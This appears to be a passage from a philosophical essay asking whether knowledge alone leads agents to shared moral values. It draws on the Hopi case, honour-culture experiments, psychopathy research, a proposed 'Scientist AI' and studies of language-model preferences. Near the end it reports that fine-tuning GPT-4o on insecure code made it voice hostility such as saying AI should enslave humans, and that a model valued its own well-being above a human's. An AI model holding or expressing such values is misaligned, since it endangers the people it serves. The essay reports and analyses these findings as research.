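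The world's societies also did not develop their values independently. Their members belong to one species, and they have spent centuries conquering, trading with and copying one another. If 190 countries now outlaw slavery, their agreement is much weaker evidence that reasoning agents reach the same values than the same agreement among civilizations on 190 separate planets would be.

### Disagreement that survives shared facts

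Evidence from disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus noticed that what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites him as an early example of the argument. Moral realists usually answer that people who disagree about morality also disagree about non-moral facts. Boyd conjectured that if people agreed on those facts, almost all ordinary moral disagreement would disappear.

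The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a counterexample among the Hopi of the American Southwest in the mid-twentieth century. His informants told him that children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and that nobody objected. Brandt tried to find a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants didn't think that birds were unable to feel pain or would be rewarded in an afterlife. If anything, they considered animals closer to humans than most white Americans did. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference in attitude.

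This case is awkward for anyone who expects knowledge of pain to produce concern about it, because both groups apparently knew that the birds could suffer. But the evidence comes from interviews by one philosopher, Brandt, who warned that the uncertainties of ethnography make firm conclusions difficult. Knowing that birds feel pain is also very different from knowing vividly what it is like to be one of these birds.

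John Doris looked for better evidence in experimental psychology, first with Stephen Stich and later with Alexandra Plakias. *As a Matter of Fact*, by Doris and Stich, relies on research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into "cultures of honour", in which a man must answer an insult or lose his reputation for strength. Nisbett and Cohen theorize that such cultures develop among herders, whose animals are easy to steal and who can't count on the police. Herding families from remote parts of Britain settled much of the American South, and Nisbett and Cohen think their attitudes persisted after their way of life ended.

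In one study, employers around the United States got a letter from an invented job-seeker with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and dared him to step outside. In the other he had stolen cars when his family needed money. The researchers rated the 112 replies and found that southern employers were more cooperative and sympathetic to the killer than northern ones were, but that the two groups' replies to the thief didn't differ. One southerner told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation, and invited him to drop in.

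For the laboratory experiments in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues studied white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An assistant bumped into some of them in a corridor and called each one an "asshole". In one experiment, the students gave saliva samples before and after. Testosterone rose by 12 per cent in insulted southerners and 6 per cent in insulted northerners, compared with 4 per cent in students from either region who had not been insulted. Cortisol, a stress hormone, also rose most in insulted southerners. In another test, a large man walked straight towards the student down a narrow hallway. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but waited until about three feet if they had just been insulted. Northerners stepped aside at about five feet either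 way.

These results are weaker than they appear. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) rechecked the original statistics and judged only the hallway result clear. The hormone results were only just statistically significant. Insulted southerners wrote more violent story endings in the first experiment but not in the second, which used different stories, and several other measures showed no difference between the regions. Some of the differences between the employers' replies were also not significant. The audit reported no known attempt to replicate the insult experiments as of January 2019. In a separate field experiment, insulted people who held strongly to honour norms were angrier than insulted people who didn't, which fits the general idea but doesn't compare northerners with southerners.

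The letters are more relevant to Boyd's conjecture than the rise in testosterone, because a rise in testosterone isn't a moral judgement and the employers who read about the killing all read the same description of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, argues that the usual ways of explaining disagreement away don't work here. Southerners would presumably apply the honour code to everyone, so they aren't biased in their own favour. Both groups know what an insult is, and nobody has shown that southerners reason badly.

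Some philosophers dispute the example. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think it shows only that northerners disapprove of such violence more strongly, which may not be a real disagreement. As an example, they prefer a study of rural Mayans in Mexico, who, unlike nearby urban Mayans and Western internet users, don't judge causing harm to be worse than failing to prevent it. Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, rejects the theory about deterring thieves and describes honour as a system for regulating contests over prestige, which makes honour cultures differ more from liberal ones. But Demetriou thinks their principles are plausible in some settings, so a realist could accept more than one set of correct values. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, uses hypotheses about how people acquire moral norms to challenge the claim that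 realists can't explain such disagreements away.

The studies support a fairly modest conclusion. People can share the facts of a case and still judge it differently, so any knowledge that would make them agree has to go beyond those facts. None of the Hopi, the employers or the Mayans knew everything about the minds of the people and animals concerned. Someone who expects people to converge after learning much more can therefore accept all the results, but needs other evidence that this learning would lead them to agree.

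### People who know the rules and aren't moved

Most people think that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school allowed it. Psychologists call this the difference between moral and conventional rules. James Blair found that psychopaths can say which acts are against the rules, but often don't treat rules against harming people differently from other rules.

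This might suggest that psychopaths lack moral knowledge. Blair and colleagues also found that psychopaths have normal bodily responses to threatening pictures but unusually weak ones to pictures of people in distress. Shaun Nichols infers that psychopaths have a defect of feeling and that their reasoning may be intact. If he is right, some people can reason as well as anyone else, yet their moral judgements don't motivate them. Doris and Stich are sympathetic to this view but accept that further research could reveal a defect of reasoning.

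Later work makes it less clear that psychopaths fail to understand the rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prison inmates a list of acts, told them how many broke moral rules, and asked them to identify which ones. Inmates with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. The earlier groups may have called every act seriously wrong to make a good impression.

Campolo can say that psychopaths don't know nearly enough, as he said of cruel people in general. A motivational internalist can say that psychopaths, like the amoral professor of ethics, don't sincerely make moral judgements. Both replies fit the findings. But if ordinary people care about strangers partly because seeing distress affects their bodies, shared biology is an obvious explanation for widespread human concern about suffering. To find out whether knowledge alone could produce this concern, we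 would have to look at agents without that bodily response.

### An artificial scientist

Campolo argues that enough knowledge makes a conscious agent moral, and he has proposed building such an agent. His "Scientist AI" would use the scientific method to form accurate models of the world, as a human researcher does, but it could lack emotions and the usual human biases. After it had studied the world for some time, researchers would inspect what it had learned. If they found something like "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable", Campolo would count this as evidence that people can know moral facts in the way they know scientific ones. If they found nothing of the kind, or at most a summary of human preferences, he would count that as evidence against it.

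Researchers could repeat the experiment with different designs to find out whether the results depended on some small choice by the programmers. This is an advantage over evidence from human history, which no one can rerun with a different species.

A second version would also act. It would start with the goal of gathering knowledge, but it could have conflicting goals and give itself new ones. Campolo suggests that one part might keep learning, another might search that knowledge for anything valuable, and a third might decide what to do. He later described a version that learns about the world from text and reasons about whether anything matters. If many such systems with different designs concluded that reducing suffering matters, he would take this as support for objective values. If many concluded that nothing matters, he thinks we should accept that morality is a human concept.

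| Result | What it would support | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The pure modeller has no belief that pain is bad | Badness isn't needed to predict anything | Pain is bad, but its badness makes no difference to predictions |
| The pure modeller has such a belief | Badness helps explain what happens | The belief is only about what creatures avoid or call "bad" |
| Agents of many designs start to prevent suffering | Agents can discover a ground of value and be moved by it | The designers' instructions or data led them there |
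| Agents scatter, or conclude that nothing matters | Knowledge alone doesn't produce shared values | They lack feelings, or don't yet know enough |

The pure modeller tests some theories more strictly than others. Railton and Boyd think moral facts help explain unrest and flourishing, so they should expect those facts to be of some use in a good model of society. A non-naturalist who thinks goodness has no effects should expect the modeller to find no moral facts, even if pain is terrible.

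Finding a belief about value would be hard. A reader of Campolo's proposal pointed out that the machine would contain enormous numbers of connected features rather than an English sentence. A couple of hundred of these features might roughly correspond to "murder", but none would match it exactly. Any good model of a dog will also represent that the dog tries to escape pain, and any good model of people will represent that they call pain bad. Researchers would need to distinguish these two beliefs from the belief that pain *is* bad.

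With a person, we would look at how the belief affects their actions. Someone who believes that a bridge is dangerous, and not only that the locals say so, stays off it. We can't use this method on the pure modeller, because it only models. Researchers could watch what the version that acts does, but only because its designers told it to search for value and act on what it found. Another reader objected that this instruction assumes what the experiment was supposed to test, since an AI could deny that anything is valuable in itself, and Campolo accepts that it could. The more serious worry is that two agents told to look for value may agree on consciousness because their designers' idea of value already points to it.

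### Whether larger language models choose alike

Nobody has built a Scientist AI, but researchers can already ask language models what they would choose. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and one in which AI systems gain the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first.

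From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the size of the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

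Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest models had circular preferences, choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x, in less than 1 per cent of sampled cases. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with their highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models with each other. They treated each model's utilities as a list of 500 numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. They found that more capable models, as measured by a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had more similar utilities, including across model families. They call this "utility convergence".

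Part of the increase might come from noise. Suppose that any two models, large or small, have underlying preferences that correlate at 0.8. If half the variation in each small model's measured utilities is random, the measured correlation between two small models will be about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. If only a tenth is random for the large models, theirs will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.72. The large models would look much more alike even though their underlying preferences were no more similar. The smaller models did choose less consistently, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that noise explains the whole effect.

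Forced choices may also make people or models appear to have values they don't have. A person who has to choose between two strangers' lives will give an answer, but it might not reflect anything they care about. And agreement about hundreds of everyday outcomes may be weak evidence of shared final values, since agents with very different final values would prefer health to illness.

Some of the study's findings would be strange to call moral knowledge. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being counted for more than that of a middle-class American. On 150 US policy questions, the models clustered on the political left. Mazeika and colleagues think the models probably converge because their training data share large amounts of text, and don't present the convergence as the discovery of a moral truth. The models they studied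 date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

### Similar pictures of the world, changeable values

Mazeika and colleagues compare their result with the finding that models' representations of the world become more alike as the models grow. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They tested whether models trained on images and models trained on text treat the same items as similar, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely. They suggest that both kinds of model are converging on one statistical picture of reality. But the best matches scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot.

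If they are right, different kinds of data about the same world lead to similar representations, much as agents who study light reach similar beliefs about it. The data aren't completely independent, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write. More importantly, the result is about how models represent things, and two models could represent a crying child in the same way but be trained to respond to the child differently.

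Research on "emergent misalignment" comes close to showing this. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect did not appear when the training examples said that the flawed code was for a computer security class.

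The training taught the model very little about the world and nothing about whether humans deserve to be free, yet the values it expressed changed sharply. The model may have only learned to play a nastier character, in which case its answers don't show what it values. But then the kinder answers it gave before may not show that either. The breadth of the change suggests the model had learned that writing treacherous code and wanting to enslave people tend to go together. It could have learned this from human writing, where villains often do more than one kind of harm.

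No current language model can stand in for Campolo's scientist, mainly because these models are trained on human writing. A model learns to predict text in which people have called pain bad, in one way or another, an enormous number of times. It would predict that text poorly if it had not learned this pattern, whether or not pain is bad. Developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of or that follow written principles, and companies often choose similar principles. Agreement among ten such models that torture is wrong is therefore like agreement among the ten agents who had the same teacher.

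This also affects Campolo's later proposal to let an AI learn about the world from text. Researchers could build that version most easily today, but we would learn the least from its agreement with us. A more informative experiment would keep human moral opinions out of the training data. Researchers might use recordings of weather, chemistry and animal behaviour, or a simulated world whose inhabitants never discuss right and wrong. They would also have to avoid rewarding the system for kindness. But a system trained without human language would be much harder to question, so researchers would have to infer its values from its behaviour.
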